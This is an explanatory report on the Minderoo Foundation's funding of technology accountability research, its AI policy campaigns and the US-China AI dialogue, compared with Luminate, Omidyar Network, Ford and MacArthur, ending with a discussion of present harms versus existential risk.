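# Minderoo Foundation among philanthropic funders of technology accountability research

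## What Minderoo has funded in technology since 2019

Minderoo Foundation is an Australian charity that Andrew and Nicola Forrest set up in 2001 as the Australian Children's Trust. Its money comes from dividends from Fortescue, the iron ore company Andrew Forrest built, and from Tattarang, the family's private investment group. In 2013, according to Minderoo Foundation's *Our leaders*, the couple became the first Australians to sign the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. A decade later they donated 220 million Fortescue shares, a fifth of their holding, which raised the endowment to about A$7.6 billion, a figure from Newswire's *Andrew and Nicola Forrest donate one-fifth of Fortescue shareholding to philanthropy*. Most of the foundation's work has had little to do with technology. It has campaigned against modern slavery, overfishing and plastic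 waste, and paid for early childhood programs, cancer research and Indigenous employment schemes.

Minderoo's technology money has gone largely to technology accountability research, which studies how technology companies and their products harm people and how law, workers or the public can hold them to account. In 2021, for example, it paid the advocacy group Reset Australia to find out what advertisers could aim at teenagers on Facebook. According to Minderoo Foundation's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), they could target children as young as 13 with advertisements for vaping, gambling, alcohol and extreme weight loss products. Facebook would also approve advertisements inviting single girls aged 13 to 17 to chat with wealthy men. Facebook and Instagram said they had changed their policies, but when the researchers tried again in September, Facebook was still approving harmful advertisements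 for children. The US senator Ed Markey cited the work in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg.

Minderoo dates its AI work to 2019, when it backed a dialogue between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. Frontier Technology, its main technology program, began about a year later and lasted until 2024. (The name does not refer to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) In its *2020 Annual Report* (2020), Minderoo described its target as lawlessness in technology. All its examples were of harm already happening: police arresting the wrong people, governments penalising welfare recipients by mistake, employers rejecting applicants without giving a reason, and banks refusing loans over faulty credit data.

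### The Tech Impact Network

In 2020 Minderoo announced A$20 million in initial grants, then about US$14 million, for a network of programs at five universities in Australia, Britain and the United States. According to the plan reprinted in Social TV's *Minderoo Foundation launches $14 million global 'Tech Impact Network'*, the network would incubate research and reform over five years. Fiona David, the foundation's research chair, said it was needed because of industry capture, in which companies shape the research that should examine them. Julia Powles, a legal scholar, designed the network. She had moved to the University of Western Australia in 2019 and had previously worked at two of the other four universities, Cambridge and New York University.

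All five programs shared three themes, which the University of Oxford's call for applications, *AI Governance Fund*, described most fully. "Tackle lawlessness" meant building public institutions strong enough to match the economic and social power of technology companies, and finding legal strategies against the harms of their dominance. "Empower workers" covered technology firms as employers, the hidden and precarious labour in their supply chains, and automation in other workplaces. "Reimagine tech" was for artists, journalists and other storytellers, in the hope of turning technology from a tool of surveillance and control into one that frees people. Minderoo set a countable aim only for the first theme. It wanted more jurisdictions to adopt laws and policies that govern big technology companies and protect human rights.

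The University of Western Australia, in Minderoo's home city of Perth, received A$4.8 million and coordinated the whole project. Powles led its Minderoo Tech & Policy Lab, based in the law school, with the data scientist Jacqueline Alderson as technology director. The lab led the work on lawlessness. In the University of Western Australia's *New tech and policy lab to tackle biggest challenges in the tech ecosystem* (2020), Powles argued that no jurisdiction in the world had the laws, policies and institutions to govern the tech sector effectively, and that the sector existed in a legal vacuum compared with other industries. The lab also supported projects elsewhere. Kimberlee Weatherall at the University of Sydney worked on private law remedies, which injured people can sue for. Will Bateman at the Australian National University worked on public law protections, and the Australian Academy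 of Science worked on data governance in professional sport.

MyNewsLA reported that UCLA's share was US$2.9 million. The money went to the Center for Critical Internet Inquiry, whose founders, Safiya Umoja Noble and Sarah T. Roberts, used it to start the Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Power. Noble spoke of "abolitionist and restorative interventions" against the harms of internet technologies, and the center's stated purpose was to hold the makers of unjust systems accountable. Racial justice was more central to the work at UCLA than in Perth.

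Minderoo gave Oxford a small-grants fund rather than a research centre. The fund was part of the university's new Institute for Ethics in AI. Students could apply for up to £500, and other awards were capped at £3,000, £10,000 or £25,000, with the largest meant for projects of two years or more. Eligible projects included experimental book clubs, theatre, installations, prototypes and work to help affected communities take part in making policy. At the fund's launch, Powles said the field needed theatre and poetry as well as scholars of history, labour and inequality, according to the university's *Minderoo-Oxford Challenge Fund in AI Governance launched*. Grants of this size can pay for events and short projects, but they cannot fund a research post for long.

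The first centre in the network was the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD) at Cambridge, housed in the university's humanities research centre, CRASSH. John Naughton, a senior research fellow there and one of MCTD's early figures, told Minderoo in 2020 that no single measure would regulate the big companies and that the place to apply pressure was their business model. By June 2022 the sociologist Gina Neff was running the centre with four researchers and three support staff (Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, 2022).

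New York University hosted the Minderoo Initiative on Technology and Society, and Meredith Whittaker was a Minderoo Research Professor there. She had worked at Google for more than a decade and co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In 2020 she complained that technology monopolies had more power than most nation states and that everyone else was trying to catch up.

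Minderoo did not publish the amounts of its initial grants to Cambridge and New York, or the total for the Oxford fund. UCLA's award was worth about A$4.1 million at the exchange rate implied by the launch announcement, and Western Australia's was A$4.8 million. If both awards, about A$8.9 million in total, came out of the initial A$20 million, about A$11 million remained for Cambridge, New York and Oxford together, minus whatever the network spent on shared costs.

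### Minderoo's own campaigns

Besides paying professors, Minderoo already wanted Frontier Technology to become a centre of advocacy in its own right in 2020, and by 2021 its staff were campaigning. University centres start from a question, at least in principle, but in this work Minderoo started from the result it wanted and used research, money and lobbying to get it. The Facebook study was research, but its findings also served the campaign for an Australian code on children's data, which Minderoo was pressing for as part of a coalition.

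Whistleblowers were an early cause for Frontier Technology, which supported California's Silenced No More Act and began promoting similar laws elsewhere. The act limits the use of non-disclosure agreements to silence victims of workplace discrimination and harassment. Ifeoma Ozoma co-sponsored it after breaking such an agreement to describe the racial discrimination she said she had experienced at Pinterest. The governor signed it on October 8, 2021. Minderoo does not say what its support consisted of, so its contribution to the act's passage is hard to judge.

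Minderoo announced in 2021 that it would also support shareholder resolutions, which are proposals that investors put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Minderoo Foundation's *Frontier Technology* (2022) called this work successful but named no company and gave no vote counts, so this is Minderoo's own assessment. The plans for the following year included more work on whistleblower protection and a fund to study the effects of the metaverse, the virtual worlds that Facebook's owner was then promoting.

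Of Minderoo's campaigns, the one for small newspapers had the clearest result. Australia's News Media Bargaining Code allows the government to "designate" a technology platform, which forces it to negotiate payments to news publishers. The threat of designation was enough to get Google and Facebook to make deals with large outlets, but small ones got nothing. Eighteen small publishers then formed the Public Interest Publishers Alliance with Minderoo's backing, Press Gazette reported, to use new rules that let them bargain as a group. By June 2022 the alliance had 24 members, including the *Greek Herald* and the *Australian Jewish News*, and a licensing deal with Google that Minderoo had brokered (Turvill, 2022, *Support for Australia's News Media Bargaining Code grows as 24 publishing minnows secure Google deals*).

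The five-year deal ran into trouble after three years. According to Muscat (2025), in *Google changes deal with small Australian publishers*, Google wanted to stop paying each publisher separately and have a third party run the scheme, arguing that the yearly applications took publishers too much effort. The trade press disagreed about how bad this was. Mumbrella's *Google reneges on deals with small publishers* described the same events as a retreat from Google's commitment to pay until 2027. Because the commercial terms are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much money the publishers stood to lose.

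### The Human Technology Institute

Minderoo also paid for AI governance work in Sydney, outside the original network. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney began its AI Corporate Governance Program in September 2022. Minderoo was the philanthropic partner, and the advisers were the accounting firm KPMG, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin and the software maker Atlassian. The foundation calls itself the program's major funder from 2023 in *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline of its work in the field, but doesn't give a figure.

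The program was for company directors. The institute surveyed 268 corporate leaders in late 2022 and early 2023 and found that most did not know where or how their organisations used AI. It then wrote guidance with the Australian Institute of Company Directors. The guidance was downloaded more than 8,000 times in its first week, which shows interest but is little evidence of whether boards behaved differently afterwards. A study with the research firm Essential Media continued the earlier focus on workers, and concluded that Australian workers were "invisible bystanders" when their employers brought in AI.

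The Human Technology Institute took nearly the opposite view of the law from the one Powles had expressed at the launch in Perth. Its *Awareness to Action* rejects the idea of an AI "wild west" and calls it a dangerous assumption, because general Australian laws, including the duties of company directors, already apply to businesses that use AI. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a law can exist without being enforced. Powles's complaint was partly about effective governance, and the institute also argued for new legislation. But responding to a "legal vacuum" and telling businesses that the law already applies to them require quite different work, and Minderoo had funded both within about two years.

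### The 2024 restructure and what remained

Minderoo grew from about 85 employees to 157 by the middle of 2020 and to around 350 in 2022. In April 2024 it told staff that about 100 people, roughly a third of the workforce, would leave or move to other roles (Thompson, *Forrests' $10b philanthropic foundation to cut 100 jobs*). Only 50 to 60 per cent of the foundation's resources were reaching beneficiaries, and the hope was to raise that to at least 70 or 80 per cent (Grogan, *Barrister and businessman Allan Myers to replace Forrests as chair of Minderoo*). The Forrests stepped down as co-chairs the same year but stayed on the board.

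After evaluating its earlier programs, the Minderoo Foundation narrowed more than ten initiatives to three pillars, which Business News' *Minderoo maps a path with 2030 vision* lists as communities, gender equality and natural ecosystems. Technology was not one of them, but the new strategy left room for "Impact Missions", which the foundation describes as a way to respond quickly to urgent crises. AI now falls under that heading, along with SafeAI, the policy campaign that Minderoo began in late 2025.

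It would be easy to blame the restructure for the end of the Tech Impact Network, but parts of the network had come loose well before 2024. The Western Australian lab is the plainest case. It is now the UWA Tech & Policy Lab, and in the 

*(Correction: the paragraph just above breaks off in a stray marker. Delete it; this version replaces it.)*

Parts of the Tech Impact Network had separated from Minderoo well before the 2024 restructure, so the restructure does not fully explain the network's end. The clearest case is the Western Australian lab, now called the UWA Tech & Policy Lab. Its staff state in *About us* that Minderoo's gifts came in 2020 and 2021 and that they have "no ongoing affiliation" with the foundation, but they give no reason. Minderoo's own list of collaborators for 2021 already omits "Minderoo" from the lab's name but keeps it in the name of Cambridge's centre, so the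 break probably came at least two years before the job cuts. The lab still operates, with a team of 20 and funding from government, industry and universities. Its stated mission is still to tackle lawlessness.

UCLA's Center for Critical Internet Inquiry also continues, under Roberts, and Noble leads a separate Center on Race & Digital Justice. Both work with the Perth lab, so some of the network's ties have outlasted Minderoo's involvement. It is unclear whether UCLA received anything after the first award. The last dated deadline in Oxford's call for applications is May 6, 2022, with later dates "to be confirmed". In New York, Whittaker left her professorship to become president of Signal, the encrypted messaging service, and it is unclear whether the initiative continued without her. Minderoo lists funding for Signal in 2025.

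The University of Technology Sydney (2025) announced that the Sydney program will run to 2027 with renewed Minderoo support and will concentrate on financial services and not-for-profit organisations.

Cambridge fared best of the original five. On July 20, 2026, the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (2026) announced a new gift from Minderoo of £3 million over three years to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD). The centre also joined the institute, which is part of the same university and works with business leaders on sustainability. The gift is for research to inform policymaking, strengthen democratic institutions and improve the governance of AI, purposes that would have fitted the 2020 network. But the new host also wants the centre to help businesses "navigate the AI transition", whereas the centre had earlier described the uncontrolled accumulation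 of power by technology companies as a major threat to democracy and the natural environment. Many of those businesses will buy AI rather than make it, so the two aims need not conflict. Neff called the move "another avenue for us to translate research into impact".

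## How Minderoo compares with Luminate, Omidyar Network, Ford and MacArthur

Minderoo's closest counterparts among large philanthropies are Luminate, Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the MacArthur Foundation. The field already had funders when Minderoo joined it. A coalition that carries the Ford Foundation's name wrote civil rights principles for big data in 2014, and Luminate began work in 2018, two years before Minderoo's Tech Impact Network. Minderoo gave its first big technology grants to universities, while most of the recent grants the other four have publicised went to advocacy groups, think tanks and newsrooms.

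### Luminate and Omidyar Network

Luminate and Omidyar Network are both funded from the fortune of Pierre Omidyar, who founded eBay in 1995. He and his wife, Pam, have given away more than US$4 billion, according to Omidyar Network. Luminate began as Omidyar Network's governance and citizen engagement initiative and became a separate organisation after about a decade, according to a profile on The Conversation. Both now belong to The Omidyar Group, the couple's umbrella organisation, which says it gives its members "governance and guidance" and help with strategy, communications and policy.

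Luminate has its headquarters in Britain and works internationally. It wants more people, especially from underrepresented groups, to have the information, rights and power to influence decisions that affect them. It sees technology as something that can help or damage democracy, and its strategy for 2022 to 2027 aims to make technology work "for, not against" democracy. It funds companies as well as charities. An older count put its funding at more than US$414 million to 348 organisations in 17 countries. Kindora's *Luminate Foundation Inc*, an entry in a third-party database, lists recent grants of US$520,000 in 2023 and US$1 million in 2024 to Liberty, a British civil liberties group, and US$1 million in 2025 for Black feminist movements around the world. None of these is plainly a technology grant, so Luminate's total giving would be a poor measure of its spending on technology accountability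 research.

Omidyar Network has moved the other way, towards technology. In the second half of 2024 it previewed a new strategy built around digital technology, with a fuller launch planned for early 2025. Its mission is now to "bend the arc of digital revolution toward shared power, prosperity, and possibility". Michele Jawando, a civil rights attorney, leads the organisation. She does not think a small group of corporations should set the limits on powerful AI tools, according to Fine Day Radio's *Civil rights attorney takes helm of eBay founder's AI philanthropy group*. Omidyar Network's grants reach well beyond AI policy. Kindora's *Omidyar Network Fund Inc* lists US$1.1 million in 2025 to Korean Immigrant Workers Advocates of Southern California, for a coalition in the state, and support for the Aspen Institute's digital program and several pooled funds. Luminate took the governance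 work with it when it separated from Omidyar Network in 2018, but their work now partly overlaps again because Omidyar Network is concerned with who holds power over technology.

### Ford and MacArthur

Edsel Ford, the son of Henry Ford, started the Ford Foundation in 1936 with US$25,000. The money he and his father left when they died in the 1940s made it the world's largest foundation, and it later sold its stake in Ford Motor Company. It now has an endowment of US$18 billion, ten offices outside the United States and more than 2,300 grantees, according to *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015* (Lake, 2026).

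Ford's technology work rests on the view that technology "is never neutral" and that its benefits and risks follow existing lines of privilege and power. Ford Foundation's *U.S. and International Strategy*, an undated page with figures from the early 2020s, gives discriminatory housing advertisements, biased policing algorithms and poor home internet access as examples. The Technology and Society program then had 118 grantees, 27 of which shared US$38 million under an institution-building scheme, an average of about US$1.4 million each. In its own assessment, Ford credits the civil rights coalition that bears its name with helping to persuade Google to ban targeted advertisements for predatory payday loans, and with city and state bans on facial recognition.

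The future of that program is uncertain. In October 2026 Ford's new president, Heather Gerken, reorganised the foundation around democracy, with seven funding areas. Technology is not one of them, although "information as a public good" is close. Ford's website now lists Technology and Society under "Our Prior Work", in a menu shown on pages such as Goodson's *Expanding Opportunities for Disability Entrepreneurship* (2026). Ford's other older programs are listed there too, so the label is not specific to technology. Pollard (2026) reported in *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers* that officials would not tell the Associated Press which grantees will lose their funding and said it was too early to know.

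The MacArthur Foundation is also funded by a dead donor's fortune, which John D. MacArthur made mainly in insurance. Its president, John Palfrey, argues that the stakes of AI are too high to leave the decisions to a handful of companies. In October 2025 the foundation was hiring a director for AI Opportunity, a new program and one of the large commitments it calls Big Bets. The program is meant to widen the group of people who create, use and benefit from AI, with a focus on jobs and the economy. That brief is more hopeful and less adversarial than "tackle lawlessness". MacArthur still funds critics of the industry. Its first US$10 million of AI grants under Humanity AI, a coalition of US foundations, included US$2 million each for the AI Now Institute and the Brookings Institution, according to a secondhand account, Granted AI's *Humanity AI $500M Foundation Coalition Launches*. Journalism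 is another large part of MacArthur's giving, and it announced further grants on December 4, 2026 in *More than $18 Million to Advance Global Journalism and Defend Press Freedom*.

### Living donors and boards

Minderoo, Luminate and Omidyar Network have living donors, while Ford and MacArthur have boards that answer to no donor. The main difference is whether the donor can still add money, sit on the board or push for a new direction. The Forrests can do all three at Minderoo, where they are still directors. Minderoo also has an endowment, as Ford and MacArthur do, so an endowment does not separate the two groups. Minderoo's was worth A$7.0 billion in June 2025, with more than half still in Fortescue shares.

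Ford's trustees elect one another and serve at most two six-year terms. They approve program strategy (Ford Foundation, *Ursula Burns, Founder of Integrum, Chairwoman of Teneo*) but leave individual grants, about 1,400 a year, to the president and senior staff (Ford Foundation, *Board of Trustees*). No member of the Ford family can cancel a grant because they have lost interest in it. Such a board can still have ties to the technology industry. When Burns became Ford's chair, she was also a director of Uber and the chipmaker TSMC.

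The record only partly supports the idea that a board is steadier than a billionaire. Technology dropped out of Minderoo's main priorities in 2024 and out of Ford's headings in 2026, less than a year after Ford's new president arrived. The better argument for Ford is that it makes such changes gradually. It will publish the new strategies in stages through 2027, and from January staff will work in three temporary units that manage existing grants while starting new ones. It is unclear how much notice Minderoo gave its technology grantees in 2024.

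Ford also gives its grantees more freedom over the money. It has long favoured general operating support, which a group can spend on whatever it needs, including rent and salaries. In November 2026 it promised to put at least half of its yearly program budget into such support, lasting three to five years. Minderoo has made a more limited change. Since July 2025 its new agreements with not-for-profit groups have had to cover the full cost of a project, including administration. A research centre funded on these terms no longer loses money on overheads, but it must still carry out the agreed project.

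| Funder | Source of money | Region | Main grantees in technology | Length and form of support | Publication of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minderoo | Andrew and Nicola Forrest (living) | Australia, Britain and the US | University centres; also runs its own campaigns | Gifts to named centres, such as three years for MCTD | Announces some sums; accounts give only totals |
| Luminate | Pierre and Pam Omidyar (living) | International, with a British headquarters | Advocacy groups and journalism | Repeated grants, some of US$1 million | Third-party databases list individual grants |
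| Omidyar Network | Pierre and Pam Omidyar (living) | Mainly the US in its recent AI work | Advocacy groups, worker groups and think tanks | Direct grants, pooled funds and investments | Third-party databases list individual grants |
| Ford | Edsel and Henry Ford (dead) | The US and ten offices abroad | Advocacy and policy groups | Mostly multiyear general support | Its own public database |
| MacArthur | John D. MacArthur (dead) | The US for AI, worldwide for journalism | Research institutes, think tanks and journalism | Large programs called Big Bets | Its own public database |

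The last column matters for checking a funder's claims. American private foundations must list their grants in public tax returns, so outsiders can often find a sum that a foundation never announced. They cannot look up Minderoo's initial grants to Cambridge and New York this way.

### The joint funds

On November 1, 2023, ten American foundations announced more than US$200 million for work on AI in the public interest, alongside a set of AI policies that Vice President Kamala Harris presented in London. Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar Network took part, with Packard, Heising-Simons, Kapor, Mozilla, Open Society, the Wallace Global Fund and the Democracy Fund. They agreed on five priorities: protecting democracy and rights, using AI for public benefit, strengthening workers, making AI companies more transparent and accountable, and helping to write international rules. Ford described the work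 as a response to both existing harms and emerging challenges.

According to Beasley (2023), in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, the foundations said they had already invested the US$200 million in AI and did not say how much more they would spend. Each kept its own money and agreed to steer future grants towards the shared priorities. The commitment therefore shows that these funders agreed on what to support, but it is weak evidence that the field had US$200 million more to spend.

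Humanity AI, which ten foundations launched in October 2025, is larger and more organised. Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network, Packard, Kapor and Mozilla had already joined the 2023 commitment, while the Doris Duke Foundation, Lumina, Mellon and the Siegel Family Endowment were new. Omidyar Network and MacArthur co-chair it, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Humanity AI*. The founders promised US$500 million over five years for democracy, education, culture, work and security. Each foundation makes "aligned" grants from its own budget, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a separate pooled fund with its own small staff.

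The pooled fund announced its first grants, worth more than US$18 million, on May 12, 2026, but set aside US$10 million of that for a later open call. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* has the fullest list of recipients for the other US$8 million. Ten organisations received US$500,000 each. Several are critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute. Others are more conventional, such as the Council on Foreign Relations, or bring companies together with academics and campaigners, such as the Partnership on AI. The Pulitzer Center will train and equip journalists who report on AI. The remaining US$3 million is for AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society that will begin with public discussions in libraries.

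None of those recipients is a university centre of the kind Minderoo set up, and the open call would have excluded most of the Tech Impact Network. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of US$75,000 to US$1 million for up to three years, and only US-based groups working with US communities may apply. It excludes projects that are mainly research or mainly about teaching people to use AI tools. The programs in Perth, Cambridge and Oxford would have been ineligible because they are outside the US, and those at UCLA and New York University would have needed to put a community in charge of the work. Humanity AI's other grants can still support research, as the award to AI Now does, but the coalition prioritised community leadership over scholarship in its largest open competition so far.

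Neither Minderoo nor Luminate was a founding member of either effort. Luminate's absence means little for the Omidyars' role, because Omidyar Network joined both and the Democracy Fund, which Pierre Omidyar also established, joined in 2023. Humanity AI invited other funders to join from the start, but the partners it named in September 2026 were still the original ten (Humanity AI, 2026). Geography is the obvious but incomplete explanation for Minderoo's absence. The coalition supports work in the United States, but Minderoo has a US charity, USA Minderoo, Inc., and has funded two American universities.

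In Europe the nearest equivalent is the European AI & Society Fund, which makes grants to technology and social justice groups and tries to bring more donors into the field. Its strategy for 2026 to 2030, *Reclaiming AI for people, society and planet*, calls for funding "free from the grip of corporate ties", reflecting much the same worry about industry capture that Minderoo had in 2020. It is unclear whether Minderoo or Luminate currently contributes to the fund.

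### How large Minderoo's technology money is

The Tech Impact Network's launch money of about US$14 million comes to US$2.8 million a year over five years. Humanity AI's pledge of US$500 million, also over five years, comes to US$100 million a year, about 36 times as much. Ten foundations share that pledge, so equal contributions would be US$10 million a year each, about three and a half times Minderoo's figure.

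Even the smaller ratio is rough. Minderoo described its A$20 million as "initial" grants, and the sum excludes its own campaigns and the Human Technology Institute. Humanity AI's figure is a pledge, and it covers education and the arts as well as the accountability of technology companies. The foundations might have made some of the aligned grants anyway. The two sums are also five years apart and not adjusted for inflation. The pooled fund had awarded US$8 million to named recipients in May 2026, which is less than Minderoo's launch money.

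Ford alone is a closer comparison, because it is a single foundation and the figures cover roughly the same period. Ford's page from the early 2020s lists an annual budget of US$14 million for its Technology and Society program, about as much as Minderoo had announced for five years. Ford also lists a separate US$50 million fund, for 2020 to 2022, for public interest technology, which trains technologists to work for governments and charities. Minderoo was a modest donor in the wider field, though a substantial new one for the five universities it chose.

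Minderoo is still a sizeable foundation. It spent A$317.6 million (roughly US$200 million) on its charitable work in the year to June 2025, up from A$210.1 million the year before. Grants and donations made up 81 per cent of that, up from 66 per cent, so a smaller share now goes to the foundation's own staff and projects. The board has approved more than A$400 million for the following year and more than A$1.1 billion for the three years to June 2028.

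Minderoo Foundation's *Financial Report 2024/2025* does not give enough detail to work out how much of this goes to technology. It divides the A$317.6 million by type of cost: A$220.4 million in grants, A$38.3 million in donations, A$27.1 million in project costs, and the rest in wages, other staff costs and contractors. It has no line for AI, oceans or early childhood. For scale only, the Tech Impact Network's launch rate of A$4 million a year would have been a little over 1 per cent of the total. Ford's US$14 million technology program budget was about 2 per cent of the more than US$600 million a year it was giving away in 2019, before counting the special funds.

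In his message in the same report, the chief executive mentions AI mainly in connection with a study of Australian attitudes to it, which he says is contributing to national policy discussions. SafeAI began after the financial year ended, so its costs fall in the next set of accounts. If Minderoo keeps the same format, most of them will probably be merged into project costs, a category that combines campaigning, research, legal analysis and public communications for every cause the foundation supports.

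## Present harms and existential risk in Minderoo's work

Funders who worry about AI disagree about which dangers to address first. Present harms are the damage that AI and digital systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, scams and worse working conditions. Existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many people think both are real, so the dispute is mostly about which should get priority in grants, parliamentary hearings and laws. Minderoo's first AI project, in 2019, was about war between nuclear powers. Its university network of 2020, which dealt with lawlessness, workers and corporate power, makes it look more like a present-harms funder.

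### Scams, weapons and concentrated power

Some of the problems Minderoo works on, such as scams, do not fit neatly into either present harms or existential risks. A criminal can clone someone's voice from a few seconds of audio, then call a relative and ask for money. This is a present harm, not an existential one, and its size is uncertain. Minderoo Foundation's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is already reshaping our world* puts losses to phone scams at more than A$23 million in the second quarter of 2024, but that figure includes scams that did not use a cloned voice. Testing models before release could help with both scams and larger risks, because a model that is good at deception and hacking is useful to a thief and also to someone attacking a power grid.

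AI weapons are harder to classify as either a present harm or an existential risk. Militaries already use AI in wars, and people killed because it helped pick the wrong target are victims of a present harm. If a government let similar software influence a nuclear launch, one error could kill millions. This is not quite an existential risk as defined above, because the software need not be advanced and some people would probably survive. "Catastrophic risk" is a better term because it covers disasters on that scale that may fall short of extinction.

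Concentrated power is a present harm that could become a long-term risk. A few companies already have great influence over what people read, what small publishers earn and who holds personal data, and this influence was a main target of the university network. Later, a few people who control very capable AI might no longer need anyone else's work or consent. If that lasted forever, most people would have lost their say in the future, but a strict definition of existential risk excludes this outcome because some humans would still be in charge.

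### The argument for putting present harms first

The usual argument has three premises: money and attention are limited, talk of extinction draws them away, and present harms are better evidenced.

Minderoo cannot spend the same A$4 million on both warehouse workers and nuclear command systems, but the field's total funding is not fixed, and it has grown fastest for work on existential risk. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that this large funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed US$168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and US$351 million in 2025. It expects to pass US$1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed US$352 million, about 25 times the launch money for Minderoo's university network.

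Other donors are growing too. According to *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), Longview directed more than US$60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and Macroscopic Ventures planned to give US$100 million in 2026. Not all of this money is for preventing extinction, since safety and security work can also reduce smaller harms. Humanity AI made its US$500 million pledge during the same boom, so growth in one kind of funding has not obviously reduced the other. But the pledge's yearly average is only a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026.

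The funding gap gives a foundation of Minderoo's size a simpler reason to fund work on present harms, one that holds even if concern about existential risk distracts nobody from them. A few million dollars would add little to Coefficient Giving's budget but could keep a university centre open. Those who favour funding existential risk work can answer that the amount of money in a field is a poor guide to how much the problem needs. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* still describes work on the challenges of an AI-driven transformation, which include existential risks, as neglected.

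The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms is older than the current AI boom. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one arts and humanities expert pointed out that thought experiments about superintelligent machines are vivid and easy to talk about, which does not make them the greatest risk. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) later tested whether such stories crowd out other worries. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

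Survey respondents were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which the public has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a respondent can worry about both kinds of risk, while a minister with time for one AI bill has to leave something out. Testing whether institutions are distracted would require following budgets, hearings and legislation over several years.

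The premise about evidence is the strongest of the three. Investigators can interview a man the police arrested because of a faulty face match, or submit a harmful advertisement to see whether Facebook approves it, but nobody can study past cases of human extinction. The editors of *Nature* made roughly this argument in 2023 when they urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI "poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disputes their editorial. Its title refers to the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve serious attention.

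Indirect evidence of larger dangers has also become harder to dismiss. In June 2026 a scientific panel set up by the United Nations warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", either on its own or through malicious users, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). The warning is a forecast, so nobody can verify it as they could a wrongful arrest. But waiting for proof is also risky, as Minderoo Foundation itself argues. It compares AI with asbestos, lead paint and cars without seatbelts, where governments acted only after the harm had grown.

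The full case for existential risk has several steps, and a sceptic can doubt any of them. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on such problems, argues that AI could replace human labour in the most valuable fields, that this could transform society, that the change could be extremely fast if AI speeds up AI research, and that such rapid change would bring existential risks. It also argues that malicious people could use AI to design new biological weapons even if AI never automates much work. This shorter argument, rather than the full case, overlaps with work Minderoo has funded.

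### The US-China dialogue

Minderoo's longest-running AI project is a series of private meetings between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, runs the meetings with the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They are "Track II" talks, meaning that the participants are academics and former officials whose agreements don't bind either government. The Berggruen Institute also helped fund the meetings, according to Brookings's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

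The first round took place in October 2019, when the two governments barely discussed the subject. Chris Meserole, who helped start the project at the Brookings Institution, explained the reasoning in Brookings's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Each country might build up military AI because it saw the other doing so, and without a channel between them, a misunderstanding could lead to a war that neither wanted. Norms against nuclear proliferation had begun between two rivals and then spread to other countries, and the organisers hoped norms for AI would do the same.

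By early 2024 the experts had agreed that AI weapons should follow the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and should operate under human oversight. They also agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Much of the remaining work was on vocabulary. The first six entries in a joint glossary included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", and the teams compared the two governments' published definitions of each term without trying to merge them. To explain why this is useful, Andrew Forrest held up a bottle of water at a business summit in 2026 and asked whether it was a projectile or a container, since two military systems that classified an object differently could misread the same event.

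In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Forrest said the forum's work "underpinned the agreement", according to Caporn's *Andrew Forrest speaks out on concerns for unconstrained AI use*. The experts had certainly reached the same principle first, and had worked quietly so that the governments could take it up. But the agreement is non-binding, and officials could have reached it without them. In Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, one of the American participants, says governments have "total deniability" about what comes out of such talks. That deniability helps participants speak freely but makes their influence very hard to trace. The dialogue probably made the agreement easier, but the public record does not support a stronger claim.

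The dialogue has continued through two changes of American president. It had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Its subject has widened. Edelman said both countries now fear that terrorists or other groups outside government control could use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Recent rounds have covered those groups, AI-enabled biotechnology and ways for the two governments to reach each other in a crisis, according to Minderoo Foundation's *Five things to expect from UNGA81*. An engineered pandemic is a standard example in the case for existential risk. Minderoo has therefore paid for discussion of a danger that Coefficient Giving also works on, although Minderoo approaches it through diplomacy.

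### SafeAI

SafeAI, Minderoo's current policy campaign, commissions opinion surveys, brings experts to meet ministers and explains AI to the public, partly through episodes of the news podcast *The Squiz*. Its stated aim is a "balanced approach" that protects people while allowing innovation.

The campaign grew out of market research. In mid-2025 the polling firm Talbot Mills ran six online focus groups for Minderoo, followed by a national survey of 2,004 adults in August. Only one respondent named AI when asked for the key issue facing Australia. The focus groups were more useful, and Minderoo Foundation's *AI* (2025) calls children and young people their "most fruitful territory". The same research found that 59 per cent of Australians agreed that AI is an existential threat to humankind. Minderoo could have used that majority to campaign about extinction, but it chose to talk mainly about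 jobs, privacy and crime.

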